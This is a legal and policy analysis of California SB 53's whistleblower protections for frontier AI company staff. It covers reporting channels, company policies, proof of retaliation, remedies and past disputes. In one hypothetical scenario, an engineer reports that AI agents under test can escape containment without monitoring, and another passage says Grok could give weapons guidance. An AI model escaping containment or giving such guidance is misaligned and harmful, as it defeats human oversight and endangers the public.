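SB 53 does not bar company lawyers from running the channel. They know what the law requires and are used to handling confidential information. But they owe their duty to the company, and if the employee later sues, the same department may help defend the case. AIWI adds that a company might claim attorney-client privilege over its discussions of a report, which could keep useful evidence from the employee. Lawyers may also need to consult technical staff to judge whether a safety test was adequate.

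A court would probably accept a channel run by lawyers if they had technical help and someone else handled complaints about the lawyers. A process that sent every complaint about the general counsel to the general counsel would be much harder to defend. A form that recorded the name of each employee who opened it would fail the more basic requirement of anonymity.

### The notice to staff

Every frontier developer, large or small, must notify covered employees of their rights. It can either keep posters up permanently in the workplace and give equivalent notices to new and remote staff, or send a written notice every year.

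A company that chooses the yearly notice must collect an acknowledgement from each covered employee, so it needs a list of them. Employees would learn from the request whether the company considers them covered. A company that relies on posters can avoid telling most of its office staff whether it considers them covered.

One advantage of posters is that people can read them without leaving a record. One insider told AIWI in an anonymous survey that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire" directly about the company's whistleblowing procedures. At least one former insider also said that managers would automatically find out if an employee took training on internal whistleblowing, according to *AI Companies*, AIWI's campaign page on these policies. AIWI doesn't give figures for its survey, and people who answer a campaign group's questions may be more worried than their colleagues. But a notice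 that reaches everyone would spare employees from having to ask.

A large frontier developer's notice should presumably explain how to use the anonymous channel, since access to that channel is one of the rights in section 1107.1.

### OpenAI's policy and its revision

OpenAI opened an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024. That October, after a public dispute over its exit agreements, it published its Raising Concerns Policy. In that version, OpenAI (2024) invited employees to report concerns to managers, human resources, the legal team or the Integrity Line. It offered feedback case by case, and only to people who gave their names. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised the role of the legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf.

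OpenAI (2026) replaced this with a 13-page policy dated 12 January, 11 days after SB 53 took effect. The compliance team now manages the Integrity Line and can exchange messages with anonymous reporters through it. Both employees and contractors can use the policy. OpenAI also tells staff that they can call the California Attorney General's hotline about violations of SB 53 or "potentially catastrophic safety issues". The state's model notice does not include all of this information.

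The legal team still handles reports of possible legal or policy violations, along with the compliance, employee relations and security teams, according to OpenAI's (2026) announcement of the new policy.

OpenAI treats reports of misconduct, including violations of law, differently from other concerns about AI safety. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and, barring extenuating circumstances, to send an update within 30 days. For other safety concerns, it promises only to tell the reporter when its review has ended, and it states that the review "is not considered a formal investigation".

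SB 53 requires monthly updates on both kinds of report if they fall within the channel's scope. OpenAI can't avoid that duty by calling its process a review, because the law also entitles the person who made the report to hear what the company has done. But a safety researcher who read only OpenAI's policy would not know to expect monthly updates.

The revision also dropped a useful rule from the 2024 policy that prohibited staff from trying to identify anyone who reported anonymously through the Integrity Line. In the new policy, OpenAI promises to respect anonymity and says it cannot access metadata that would reveal the reporter. That guards against technical tracing, but a manager could still work out who wrote a report from its contents.

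OpenAI promises not to retaliate against people who report in good faith, but it defines good faith as a "reasonable belief". Its policy might therefore give an employee who made an honest but careless report no more protection than section 1107.1(a) does.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the revised policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. AIWI found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it began the revision before receiving the recommendations, so it is hard to know how much difference they made.

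AIWI also listed four SB 53 requirements that it could not find in the policy. It was right that the law requires monthly updates and quarterly sharing with officers and directors. It said companies must both notify staff yearly and keep a notice permanently on display, but they may choose either. It thought the law required a separate process for complaints about senior leaders, but the law only lets a company leave the accused person out of the quarterly sharing. These omissions do not show that OpenAI is breaking the law, because it can meet its duties without describing them in the policy.

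A company can open its internal reporting channel to more people than SB 53 requires without conceding that they are covered employees. OpenAI, for example, lets contractors use its Integrity Line, although SB 53 does not protect them. AIWI therefore reads too much into the policy when it suggests that OpenAI seems to regard all its employees as covered because they can all use the line.

Wider access may also come with weaker protection. AIWI warns that courts may not enforce a company's promise not to retaliate, especially if the employment contract lets the company dismiss staff at will. A contractor who uses the Integrity Line would have to rely mainly on OpenAI keeping that promise.

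### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. It covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety policy. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), employees can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside hotline provider. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concern him.

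Anthropic wrote the policy for employees and board members, but AIWI thinks it also covers research partners such as organisations that evaluate models. SB 53 does not cover these evaluators, so even a voluntary promise could be valuable to them.

Anthropic released a revised version internally in February and posted it on 24 March 2026. The revision added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might violate the RSP. The informal option could help someone who has noticed a problem but isn't ready to accuse anyone.

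The published policy does not match what SB 53 requires the channel to cover, because the framework Anthropic must follow under the act is its Frontier Compliance Framework, not the RSP. The two documents overlap, but the Frontier Compliance Framework covers, for example, cyber offence, which is not among the RSP's capability thresholds. If Anthropic skipped a cyber test that only the Frontier Compliance Framework required, it would violate the transparency chapter, but the published reporting policy would not obviously apply.

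In July 2026, Anthropic still described its anonymous channel as "specifically" for possible violations of its RSP commitments. Its other two channels for safety concerns were an emergency alert system and a general forum for suggesting improvements.

Anthropic's internal rules are probably broader than its published policy. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey released in November, Anthropic said its whistleblowing policy covered violations of law, as well as credible safety concerns that might not break any policy. AIWI also notes that Anthropic handles other misconduct under unpublished policies. Covered employees may therefore have everything SB 53 requires, but outsiders can't confirm it.

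### Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

None of the other probable large frontier developers had published a full whistleblowing policy by early June 2026, so most of what outsiders know comes from the companies' survey answers.

| Company | Was the policy public by June 2026? | Can staff report anonymously? | Who receives reports? | Updates to the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, with two-way contact | Compliance team, for the anonymous line | One within 30 days for misconduct; no deadline for safety concerns |
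| Anthropic | Only for breaches of the RSP | Yes, through an outside hotline | Responsible Scaling Officer, as of December 2025 | No deadline known |
| Google DeepMind | No, only Google's code of conduct | Yes, by its own account | Compliance, legal and human resources staff, among others | Within 30 days, by its own account in 2025 |
| Meta | No, only its code of conduct and harassment policy | Planned for AI risks | Planned: governance staff and two senior AI executives | Unpublished |
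| xAI | No | Yes, by its own account | Legal or human resources staff, or a manager | No deadline, by its own account in 2025 |

Google DeepMind gave some of the strongest answers in the 2025 survey. It claimed that it acknowledges reports within 7 days, sends updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90. It also said employees can take a concern to regulators if it misses a deadline. If this is accurate, its process may come close to what SB 53 requires. But employees can hold a company to a deadline only if they know about it, and by June 2026 Google had published only its general code of conduct.

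Meta told the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) that it was still developing a protocol for reports about AI risks. The protocol would cover breaches of Meta's safety framework and "specific and substantial" dangers from catastrophic risk, a phrase that matches SB 53. If Meta was already a large frontier developer, it should have had a working channel by then. Its existing complaints process might have met the requirement, but the policy behind it was not public.

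Under Meta's planned protocol, all reports would go to its Chief AI Officer, its Director of Alignment and Risk, and an internal governance function. The two executives could act on a warning quickly, but they may also have approved the decision an employee wants to report, and Meta has not explained what would happen in that case.

xAI's answers are the most worrying. It told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that its policy covered violations of law, and it did not select the option for safety concerns that break no policy. SB 53 has required large developers to accept reports of such dangers since January 2026. xAI may have updated its policy, but it did not answer the institute's 2026 survey. Asked in an earlier survey to explain why the policy was private, xAI replied that it "only applies to xAI employees", as the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded. That does not explain much,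 since OpenAI's policy is also mainly for its own staff.

The Future of Life Institute names Microsoft, which it does not grade, as an example of high transparency about internal whistleblowing, along with Volkswagen and Siemens. It says that large companies like these publish yearly whistleblowing statistics. Such figures suggest that a large technology company can publish this information without much harm to itself, but they would not show whether Microsoft needs a channel under SB 53 or has one that meets the law's requirements.

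### The campaign to publish the policies

SB 53 requires companies to tell covered employees about their rights, but it doesn't require them to publish their internal policies. In July 2025, AIWI began a campaign called Publish Your Policies to persuade companies to do so. More than 35 signatories joined, including former AI company employees, legal experts and academics.

AIWI asks companies to publish at least their whistleblowing policy, including its reporting channels, investigation procedures and deadlines, which it calls Level 1 transparency. Level 2 adds evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, and how many people complained of retaliation. AIWI argues that a whistleblowing policy contains no trade secrets, and cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

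AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company had responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, but he declined to name the company. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not respond when Transformer asked whether they would publish their policies.

The campaign has had modest results. Only OpenAI had published a policy when it began. Anthropic published its partial policy in December 2025, and OpenAI released its longer version the next month. The Information suggested that OpenAI's revision could put pressure on other companies, but the Future of Life Institute found no full public policy at Google, Meta or xAI in evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. In June 2026, the campaign's table still listed only OpenAI at Level 1 transparency and no company at Level 2. Anthropic presumably did not qualify for Level 1 because its policy covers only the RSP.

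AIWI credited Anthropic with publishing its policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That may be too generous, because Anthropic published it two weeks before SB 53's channel requirement took effect. The law didn't require Anthropic to publish the policy, but the company had good reason to be working on its reporting procedures at the time.

The Future of Life Institute scored the companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 criteria, such as confidentiality, deadlines and protection against retaliation. Anthropic averaged 5.7 out of 10, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The institute counted survey answers as well as published documents, so Google could come second without publishing a policy. It gave no points where it had no information, so a company may have measures that its score doesn't reflect.

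Some of the individual scores are also doubtful. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way contact, although OpenAI promises this in its 2026 policy. It gave OpenAI full marks for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, but AIWI found no such process in the same policy. The averages are probably too rough to rank the top three companies, but they separate those three from xAI.

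The scores for deadlines are more useful for judging the companies against SB 53. On whether they promise feedback within three months, the institute gave Anthropic no points and Google 2 out of 10, which is much lower than one would expect from Google DeepMind's 2025 survey answers. If either company is a large frontier developer, SB 53 requires it to give a covered employee who uses the channel an update every month.

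No company earned any points for measuring how well its reporting system works, and SB 53 does not require companies to publish even the number of reports they receive through their internal channels.

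## How is retaliation proved and remedied?

Under SB 53's section 1107.1(a), a frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for a protected disclosure, which is a report of a danger or violation to one of the recipients the law lists. The developer also may not make, adopt, enforce or enter into a rule, policy or contract that prevents such a disclosure.

### Contracts that prevent a report

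Section 1102.5 already barred rules and policies that stop employees from reporting violations of law, but it does not mention contracts. SB 53 bars developers from making or enforcing contracts that prevent reporting, so it also affects agreements signed before 2026. If an engineer signed a confidentiality agreement in 2023 that made no exception for reports to the state, her company can't use it now to stop her from telling the Attorney General about a dangerous model.

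Section 1107.1(b) also bars a developer from entering into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making any report that section 1102.5 protects, even one unrelated to AI, such as a report of tax fraud. This clause covers only new contracts, but an employee with an older agreement could argue that a standard form used for all staff is a "policy" under section 1102.5.

The word "prevents" is open to some dispute. Suppose a contract allows employees to contact the Attorney General but requires them to tell the company's lawyers ten days beforehand. The company could argue that this only delays a report. But if the company plans to release a model in a week, the report would arrive too late, so a court would probably refuse to enforce the clause.

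A company can also make it expensive to resign in protest, for example by demanding that the employee repay a signing bonus. Hanson Bridgett's *2026 California Labor Employment Update* (2025) describes a separate new law that broadly prohibits contract terms requiring employees to repay money because they leave.

### What counts as retaliation?

SB 53 does not define retaliation. *Retaliation and Discrimination Complaints*, from the California Labor Commissioner's Office, gives examples including dismissal, demotion, suspension, cuts in pay or hours, refusal to promote, and threats related to immigration.

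The most useful test for less obvious cases comes from *Yanowitz v. L'Oreal* (2005), a discrimination case in which the California Supreme Court held that an employer's action must materially affect the terms, conditions or privileges of employment. This includes treatment that is reasonably likely to damage an employee's job performance or prospects of promotion, and a court can consider a series of smaller acts together. Social slights, such as colleagues no longer eating lunch with an employee, are not enough. Cutting off a safety researcher's access to the company's most capable models would probably meet the test, because she could no longer do her job.

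The court rejected a broader test that would have covered anything likely to deter employees from speaking up. It reasoned that the discrimination statute should protect people equally against discrimination and against retaliation for opposing it. That reason does not apply to SB 53, which requires judges to consider the "chilling effect" on colleagues when deciding on a temporary injunction. A whistleblower's lawyer could argue for the broader test, though a court may well prefer the familiar one.

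AI companies often pay staff partly in shares. If the company is private, employees may be able to sell those shares only in a tender offer, when the company or outside investors offer to buy them. No California court seems to have decided whether excluding a whistleblower from a tender offer is retaliation.

Cancelling shares that an employee has already earned should count, since it takes away part of her pay. An engineer who went to the Attorney General would also have a good case if her company let every other employee sell up to $500,000 in shares but excluded her. Her colleagues could turn part of their pay into cash and she couldn't, and the *Yanowitz* court said judges should interpret the "privileges" of employment liberally and with an appreciation of how workplaces operate. The company could reply that she still owns her shares and that it never promised her a sale. Her case would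 be harder if she had already left, because the company could argue that she no longer had any terms of employment for it to change.

Section 1102.5 also protects employees whom the company wrongly suspects of reporting or thinks may report in future, but SB 53 forbids retaliation only "for disclosing". If a company fired an evaluator over an anonymous report he hadn't made, section 1102.5 would protect him as long as the report alleged a violation. If the report described only a danger that broke no law, the company could argue that SB 53 did not protect him because he had disclosed nothing.

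Section 1102.5 also protects an employee who refuses to take part in illegal activity, such as writing a transparency report she knows to be false. SB 53 does not protect an employee who refuses to do dangerous but lawful work.

### The two-step proof

Section 1107.1(g) sets out how a covered employee proves retaliation in court:

1. The employee must show by a preponderance of the evidence that her report was a contributing factor in what the company did to her. A preponderance means that this is more likely than not.
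2. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing for legitimate, independent reasons even if she had not reported. Clear and convincing evidence makes a claim highly probable.

The Legislature copied this rule almost word for word from section 1102.6, which governs claims under section 1102.5. The best guide to the rule is therefore the California Supreme Court's decision in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (Kruger, 2022).

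Wallen Lawson sold paint for PPG in Lowe's stores. He said his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint to shades nobody had ordered, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson refused and complained twice to PPG's ethics hotline. PPG had put him on a performance improvement plan that spring after he missed sales targets, and some months later fired him for failing to meet the plan's goals. The supervisor he had accused was one of two managers who recommended firing him.

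A federal trial court ruled for PPG without a trial because Lawson had not shown that the company's stated reason for firing him was a pretext. The court had used a test from discrimination law, which is designed to find the one true reason for a dismissal. The California Supreme Court held that this was the wrong test. Kruger explained that an employer may have a genuine complaint about an employee's work and also want to punish the employee for reporting. If the wish to punish contributed to the dismissal, the employee has met their burden, and the burden of proof shifts to the employer. The Supreme Court did not decide whether Lawson should win.

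The same rule applies when a company asks a judge to end the case before trial. Otherwise employees would have to show that retaliation was in effect the only reason for the company's action just to reach trial, where they would only have to show that it was one of the reasons.

### A dismissal, step by step

Suppose an engineer at a large frontier developer is responsible for keeping AI agents contained during tests.

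- **15 January:** Her annual review rates her "below expectations" because she finished three projects late. Her manager plans to review her progress in June.
- **9 April:** She tells the Attorney General that the agents can escape and that the company has dropped the monitoring its framework promises.
- **20 April:** Her manager finds out and writes to a director that he can't trust her on the team any more.
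- **1 May:** The company fires her and cites the January review.

At the first step, she would rely on the manager's message, the 22 days between her report and her dismissal, and the company's decision not to wait until June. Together these probably show that the report contributed to her dismissal, even if her managers were also unhappy with her work.

The company must then prove that it would have fired her anyway. Under the model jury instruction in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 4604. Affirmative Defense* (2013), jurors decide whether the employer would have done so "at that time", so showing that she would probably have lost her job in June would not be enough. The company's case would be weaker if two colleagues with the same rating had kept their jobs.

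The high standard of proof could decide a close case. Suppose the jury thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have fired her on 1 May even without the report. That would meet a "more likely than not" standard but hardly a "clear and convincing" one, so she would win.

The result would probably be different if the company had a dated record showing that it had approved her dismissal on 2 April, a week before she wrote to the Attorney General. She would struggle even at the first step, because her report could hardly have contributed to a decision the company had already made.

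A company that succeeds at the second step may owe nothing, even if it wanted to retaliate. *Courts Clarify California Whistleblower Law* (Borkenheim, 2025) describes the case of a Los Angeles sheriff's deputy who reported a confrontation with a retired colleague. The jury found that his report had contributed to the department's actions against him, but that the department would have taken them anyway. It awarded him no damages, and in July 2025 an appeals court held that he could not recover his legal fees either. That case concerned section 1102.5, but SB 53 likewise allows fees only after a "successful action".

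### Is there a presumption of retaliation?

SB 53 does not presume that a dismissal soon after a report was retaliation, a presumption that would make the engineer's case easier. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023) adds such a presumption, lasting 90 days, only to section 98.6 of the Labor Code, a broader ban on retaliation, and to the equal pay law, although the National Law Review's *New California Law Makes It Easier for Employees to Establish Retaliation Claims* (2023) places it in section 1102.5.

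A whistleblower may still be able to use it by also suing under section 98.6. That section protects conduct described in Chapter 5, the Labor Code chapter that contains section 1102.5, so it should help an employee who reported a violation. Section 98.6 does not list Chapter 5.1, SB 53's whistleblower chapter, but it also forbids retaliation for exercising "any rights afforded" to an employee. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497 (Smallwood-Cuevas)* (2023), a court has interpreted this phrase to mean rights under the Labor Code. Those would include the right to report a danger.

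If the presumption applied, the engineer would at first have to show only that the company knew about her report and fired her within 90 days. The company could answer with evidence of a legitimate reason. For example, the committee says an employer could still fire a worker it catches stealing the day after the worker complains. Without the presumption, a court can still treat the timing as evidence. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the 2023 bill, pointed out that courts already do so but don't always find a 90-day gap short enough to suggest retaliation.

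### Temporary injunctions

A lawsuit can take years, and an engineer who wins may have lost her career in the meantime. SB 53 therefore lets a covered employee ask a court for a temporary injunction, an order that applies while the case continues. She could ask the judge to reinstate her, restore her access to shares, or stop the company from enforcing a contract against her.

She must show "reasonable cause" to believe a violation has occurred, which is easier than proving the violation. The judge must also consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. If her colleagues stopped raising concerns after the company dismissed her in front of them, that would be a reason to grant the order.

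The company can't pause the injunction by appealing. In California, an appeal usually suspends an order that requires someone to act, such as an order to rehire an employee, so without this rule a company could keep a whistleblower out of work for the whole appeal.

The judge still has some discretion, since the order must be "appropriate" and "just and proper". A judge who hesitated to restore a dismissed engineer's access to model weights might order the company to keep paying her instead. The injunction also doesn't stop the company from disciplining her for unrelated misconduct.

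Employees outside the covered group who report a violation can seek similar orders under other sections of the Labor Code, according to LawAI.

### Damages, fees and penalties

The remedies are clearer for an employee who reported a violation than for one who reported only a lawful danger.

| Remedy | Any employee who reported a violation | Covered employee who reported only a danger |
|---|---|---|
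| Temporary injunction | Yes | Yes |
| Damages | Yes | Probably, but SB 53 has no damages clause |
| Attorney's fees after winning | If the court awards them | If the court awards them |
| Penalty of up to $10,000, paid to the employee | Yes | Doubtful |
| Complaint to the Labor Commissioner | Yes | Doubtful |

**Damages.** Section 1105 lets employees sue for damages over retaliation that section 1102.5 forbids, as Kruger noted in *Lawson*. A jury can award past and future lost earnings and compensation for mental suffering, according to the model verdict form in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. VF-4602. Whistleblower Protection* (2015).

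SB 53 refers to civil actions but never mentions damages. It preserves remedies under other state laws, so a dismissed employee who reported only a danger could also bring the common-law claim for dismissal in violation of public policy, which can lead to punitive damages if the company acted with malice, oppression or fraud. That claim would not help an employee who was only demoted. A court might well allow damages under SB 53 itself, since the Legislature would have had little reason to set rules of proof for lawsuits that could not compensate anyone.

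A court may choose whether to order the company to pay a successful employee's reasonable legal fees. Smith (2026) writes in *Labor Code 1102.5 California* that many sound claims became worth bringing only after the Legislature added a similar fee rule to section 1102.5 in 2021.

Under section 1102.5, an employer can owe a penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation. Since 2024, that money has gone to the employee. SB 53 contains no penalty for retaliation, so a covered employee who reported only a danger would have to argue that section 98.6, which has its own $10,000 penalty, applies to her.

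The $1 million penalty in the transparency chapter applies when a large frontier developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden false statement, fails to report an incident, or violates its own framework. CEB tells lawyers that retaliation could increase the risk of statutory penalties, but retaliation is not one of the grounds for this penalty, so a company would not owe it just for firing a whistleblower. The company might owe it if its published framework promised not to retaliate, because the firing would then violate the framework. A company can avoid that risk by putting the promise in a separate whistleblowing policy.

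### The Labor Commissioner and filing deadlines

An employee can complain to the Labor Commissioner, who enforces many of the state's employment laws, instead of going straight to court. The Labor Commissioner's Office document *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*, dated June 2026, includes section 1102.5 but not section 1107.1. The Legislature seems to have expected the Commissioner to play some role under SB 53, since section 1107.1 refers to administrative proceedings and to a review procedure for the Commissioner's citations. Until the office clarifies its position, an employee who reported only a danger can't count on the office to take her case.

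The 2023 bill's author told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the Labor Commissioner had dismissed just over 90% of retaliation complaints, largely because workers had to prove the employer's motive without access to its records. That figure covers every industry. It also predates the 90-day presumption, so the dismissal rate may have fallen since.

Employees generally have one year from the retaliation to complain to the Commissioner. According to the California Labor Commissioner's Office's *How to file a retaliation/discrimination complaint* (2026), someone who misses the deadline may still be able to sue. SB 53 sets no deadline for lawsuits. California's general limit is three years for a claim created by a statute, but two for wrongful dismissal and often one for penalties. The engineer fired on 1 May would be safest filing all her claims within a year.

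### Arbitration

Many US employers require staff to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. SB 53 does not forbid this. Section 432.6 of the Labor Code bars employers from requiring people to give up their right to sue over Labor Code violations in order to get or keep a job. But a court order stops the Labor Commissioner from enforcing that ban against arbitration agreements covered by the Federal Arbitration Act, which applies to most private employment contracts.

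An arbitrator should apply the same two-step proof and can award damages. But no jury hears the case, the hearing is usually private, and the losing side has little chance of appeal. If the engineer won, her colleagues might never learn that the company had retaliated.

Arbitration could also make an injunction harder to obtain. SB 53 provides for injunctions "in a civil action or administrative proceeding", and a company could argue that arbitration is neither. California's general arbitration law lets courts grant temporary orders in disputes subject to arbitration, but typically only if the arbitrator's decision might otherwise come too late to help. The engineer could argue that SB 53's easier test should still apply, because she would be asking a court for the order.

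In 2025 the California Supreme Court held that a company that pays an arbitrator's fees late loses its right to arbitrate only if the late payment was wilful or otherwise inexcusable, according to Hanson Bridgett. Employees previously had a better chance of escaping arbitration when a company paid late.

An arbitration agreement does not bind the state, so the Attorney General can still investigate the danger and the Labor Commissioner can still consider a complaint. SB 53 forbids the company to enforce any confidentiality terms in the agreement that would stop a covered employee from making a protected disclosure.

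### Would these remedies deter a large company?

LawAI is plainly right that a $10,000 penalty will not deter companies of this size. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue, the minimum for a large frontier developer, takes in $10,000 in less than 11 minutes.

LawAI acknowledges that a private lawsuit could be a stronger deterrent. If the dismissed engineer earned $1 million a year, mostly in shares, and needed nine months to find a similar job, her lost pay alone would be $750,000, or 75 times the maximum penalty. She might claim much more if the shares rose sharply in that time. But a company that expected to earn billions from a new model could still decide that keeping a safety problem quiet until the launch was worth what it would have to pay her.

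The injunction is probably the better deterrent. A company gains little from firing an engineer if a judge can reinstate her within weeks. A lawsuit in open court also lets her lawyers demand internal documents about the danger she reported, and the company may fear their publication more than the damages. Arbitration weakens this deterrent, and a company can require it simply by including a standard clause in the employment contract.

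The Legislature could have strengthened the law by adding retaliation to the list of violations that carry the $1 million penalty. That sum is small for these companies, but it would have given the Attorney General a direct reason to sue over a dismissal. He might already be able to sue under the unfair competition law, but SB 53 leaves enforcement mainly to the employee, who may have just lost her income and signed away her right to a public trial.

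## Would the law have protected employees in earlier disputes?

No court seems to have applied SB 53's whistleblower chapter yet, so the best way to test it is to run real disputes through its text. Most of them began before the law took effect on 1 January 2026, when the people involved had only older laws to rely on. Four questions decide whether SB 53 would have helped:

- Was the person a covered employee?
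- Was the subject a danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the transparency chapter?
- Did the person tell someone on the law's list of recipients?
- Did the company retaliate, or use a contract to keep the person quiet?

An employee whom SB 53 does not cover may still have a claim under section 1102.5 if they reported a suspected violation of some law.

Protection in the older disputes would also have depended on the company being a frontier developer at the time, which is a generous assumption. In 2020, Google had not trained any model with close to the threshold of 10^26 operations. GPT-4, the largest publicly known OpenAI model in early 2024, was trained with about a fifth of that. OpenAI might already have begun a training run above the threshold, which would have been enough, but an employee who sued would have had to prove it.

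### Subjects the law leaves out

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020. She had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models, such as biased training data and energy use. Her managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of its Google authors. She set conditions for doing so and said she would otherwise arrange a date to leave. She also wrote to a group of colleagues criticising the company's record on diversity. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, and its head of AI, Jeff Dean, said the paper had ignored relevant research. Gebru says Google fired her.

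Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, in February 2021. It said she had broken its security policies and code of conduct by moving confidential documents and colleagues' private data out of the company. According to press reports at the time, she had used a script to search her messages for evidence of how Google had mistreated Gebru.

SB 53 would not have helped either of them. They worked on fairness and the social effects of AI, so they probably weren't responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. Even if they had been, the law's list of catastrophic risks doesn't include biased text, and its protections don't cover disclosures to the public, such as a research paper. Laws that already existed would have served them better. Section 1102.5 protects an employee who tells a manager that the company is unlawfully discriminating against women, and California's discrimination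 law forbids retaliation for opposing such discrimination. Google could still have defended itself by proving that it acted because of the documents or the resignation.

A dispute from the first weeks after SB 53 took effect has the same problem. Ryan Beiermeister led the OpenAI team that writes the usage rules for ChatGPT and the company's other products. She told colleagues that she opposed the company's plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI fired her in January 2026, after a leave of absence, for allegedly discriminating against a male employee. Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

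Beiermeister might have been a covered employee if her team's rules included a ban on using ChatGPT to make weapons. But an adult mode poses none of the dangers listed in SB 53, so the law would not require OpenAI to prove its reason for firing her. She could use section 1102.5 only if she had warned someone with the right authority that the launch would break a law, such as one protecting children. Simply thinking that a lawful product was a bad idea would not protect her under either law.

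### Warnings to managers and directors

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 he argued in a memo that the company's security was too weak to stop a foreign government from stealing its model weights or technical secrets. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had shared the memo with colleagues and, after a serious security incident, with board members. The company had given him a formal warning for taking it to the board.

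OpenAI fired him in April 2024, ostensibly for leaking. He had sent three outside researchers a document about planning for safety and security. He says that he had removed the sensitive parts and that such sharing was normal at the company. He also says OpenAI told him it was firing him, rather than warning him again, because of the memo. OpenAI denies that his security concerns led to his departure and disputes his description of its security.

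SB 53 could have changed this case more than any other from before 2025. Aschenbrenner's job was to keep AI systems under human control, so he would have been a covered employee on almost any reading, and board members very probably count as people with authority over him. It is less clear that the subject of his memo would have qualified, because the theft of a model's weights isn't a catastrophic risk in itself. He would have needed reasonable cause to believe that a thief could use the model for something on the law's list, such as expert help with a biological weapon, and it is doubtful that any OpenAI model of 2023 was capable enough for that.

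He would have an easier route now. A large developer must publish a framework that addresses how it secures its unreleased models. If the company's actual security fell short of its framework, he could report the violation without having to predict any deaths.

The rules of proof would also favour him. If OpenAI did tell him that the memo was why he was fired rather than warned, then the memo contributed to his dismissal, and OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired him for sharing the document alone. It might be able to prove this if it had fired other people for similar sharing, since outside researchers are not on SB 53's list of recipients.

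Devin Kim's case against xAI involves similar warnings, which his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight describe in much more detail in *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026). The complaint gives only Kim's side, and Claims Journal reported that xAI and its owner, SpaceX, did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had around 30 employees, and later led its research tools. He says he warned in January 2025 that the company's chatbot, Grok, could give people usable guidance on making bombs or biological weapons. In July he proposed stronger tests for biological risks and more training to make Grok refuse dangerous questions. His supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, allegedly responded to such concerns by saying that "AI safety is useless".

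Kim moved to the safety team full time in July 2025. In August he sent the legal department a report on racial bias in Grok, and on Friday 12 September he briefed Elon Musk on the project. Ba fired him the following Monday, saying it was "not working out". Kim had planned to present the work to the company's leaders that week.

Under SB 53, Kim would almost certainly have been a covered employee from July, because he was collecting data on catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. Ba and Musk both had authority over him. His warnings about biological weapons fit the law's list of protected subjects, but his findings about racial bias do not, and he was reporting the bias findings just before he lost his job. He would have had to persuade a jury that warnings made two to eight months earlier also contributed to the loss of his job. Ba's alleged contempt for safety work in general would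 have helped him do so.

Because section 1102.5 requires a suspected violation of law, Kim's lawyers had to find laws that a chatbot's answers about weapons might break. One is a federal statute on spreading information about explosives and weapons of mass destruction. They argue that xAI knew or had reason to know that some users intended violence. Under SB 53, a covered employee who gave the same warning today could report the danger itself without making that argument.

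Kim also alleges that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a model to avoid safety tests required by EU rules, until Musk intervened. Section 1102.5 covers violations of federal, state and local law, so a breach of European rules alone would not qualify. Since January 2026, a materially false statement about catastrophic risk can also violate California's transparency chapter, which would give an employee in the same position a violation of state law to report.

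### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) points out that the promise would have applied even to criticism based on public facts. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, had left that April without signing. He expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

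OpenAI backed down within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. OpenAI apologised and told former employees that it would not enforce the promise, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

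SB 53 would have outlawed only part of this arrangement. Suppose a safety researcher with $1 million in vested equity resigns today, and her company gives her two months to sign a non-disparagement agreement or lose the equity. If the agreement makes no exception for reports to the authorities, the company may not use it to stop her from warning the Attorney General. But the company can add a sentence allowing such reports, and SB 53 would then let it enforce her promise never to criticise the company in a newspaper. Other laws might still stop it from taking the equity.

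SB 53 would apply poorly to Kokotajlo's own case. It is unclear whether his governance work made him a covered employee. He also refused to sign the exit papers, so no contract bound him. OpenAI would have been punishing him for declining to promise silence, whereas the act forbids retaliation against an employee "for disclosing" something. The act also forbids a "policy" that prevents protected reports, and he could have argued that the standard exit papers were one, but he would have had to do so as a former employee.

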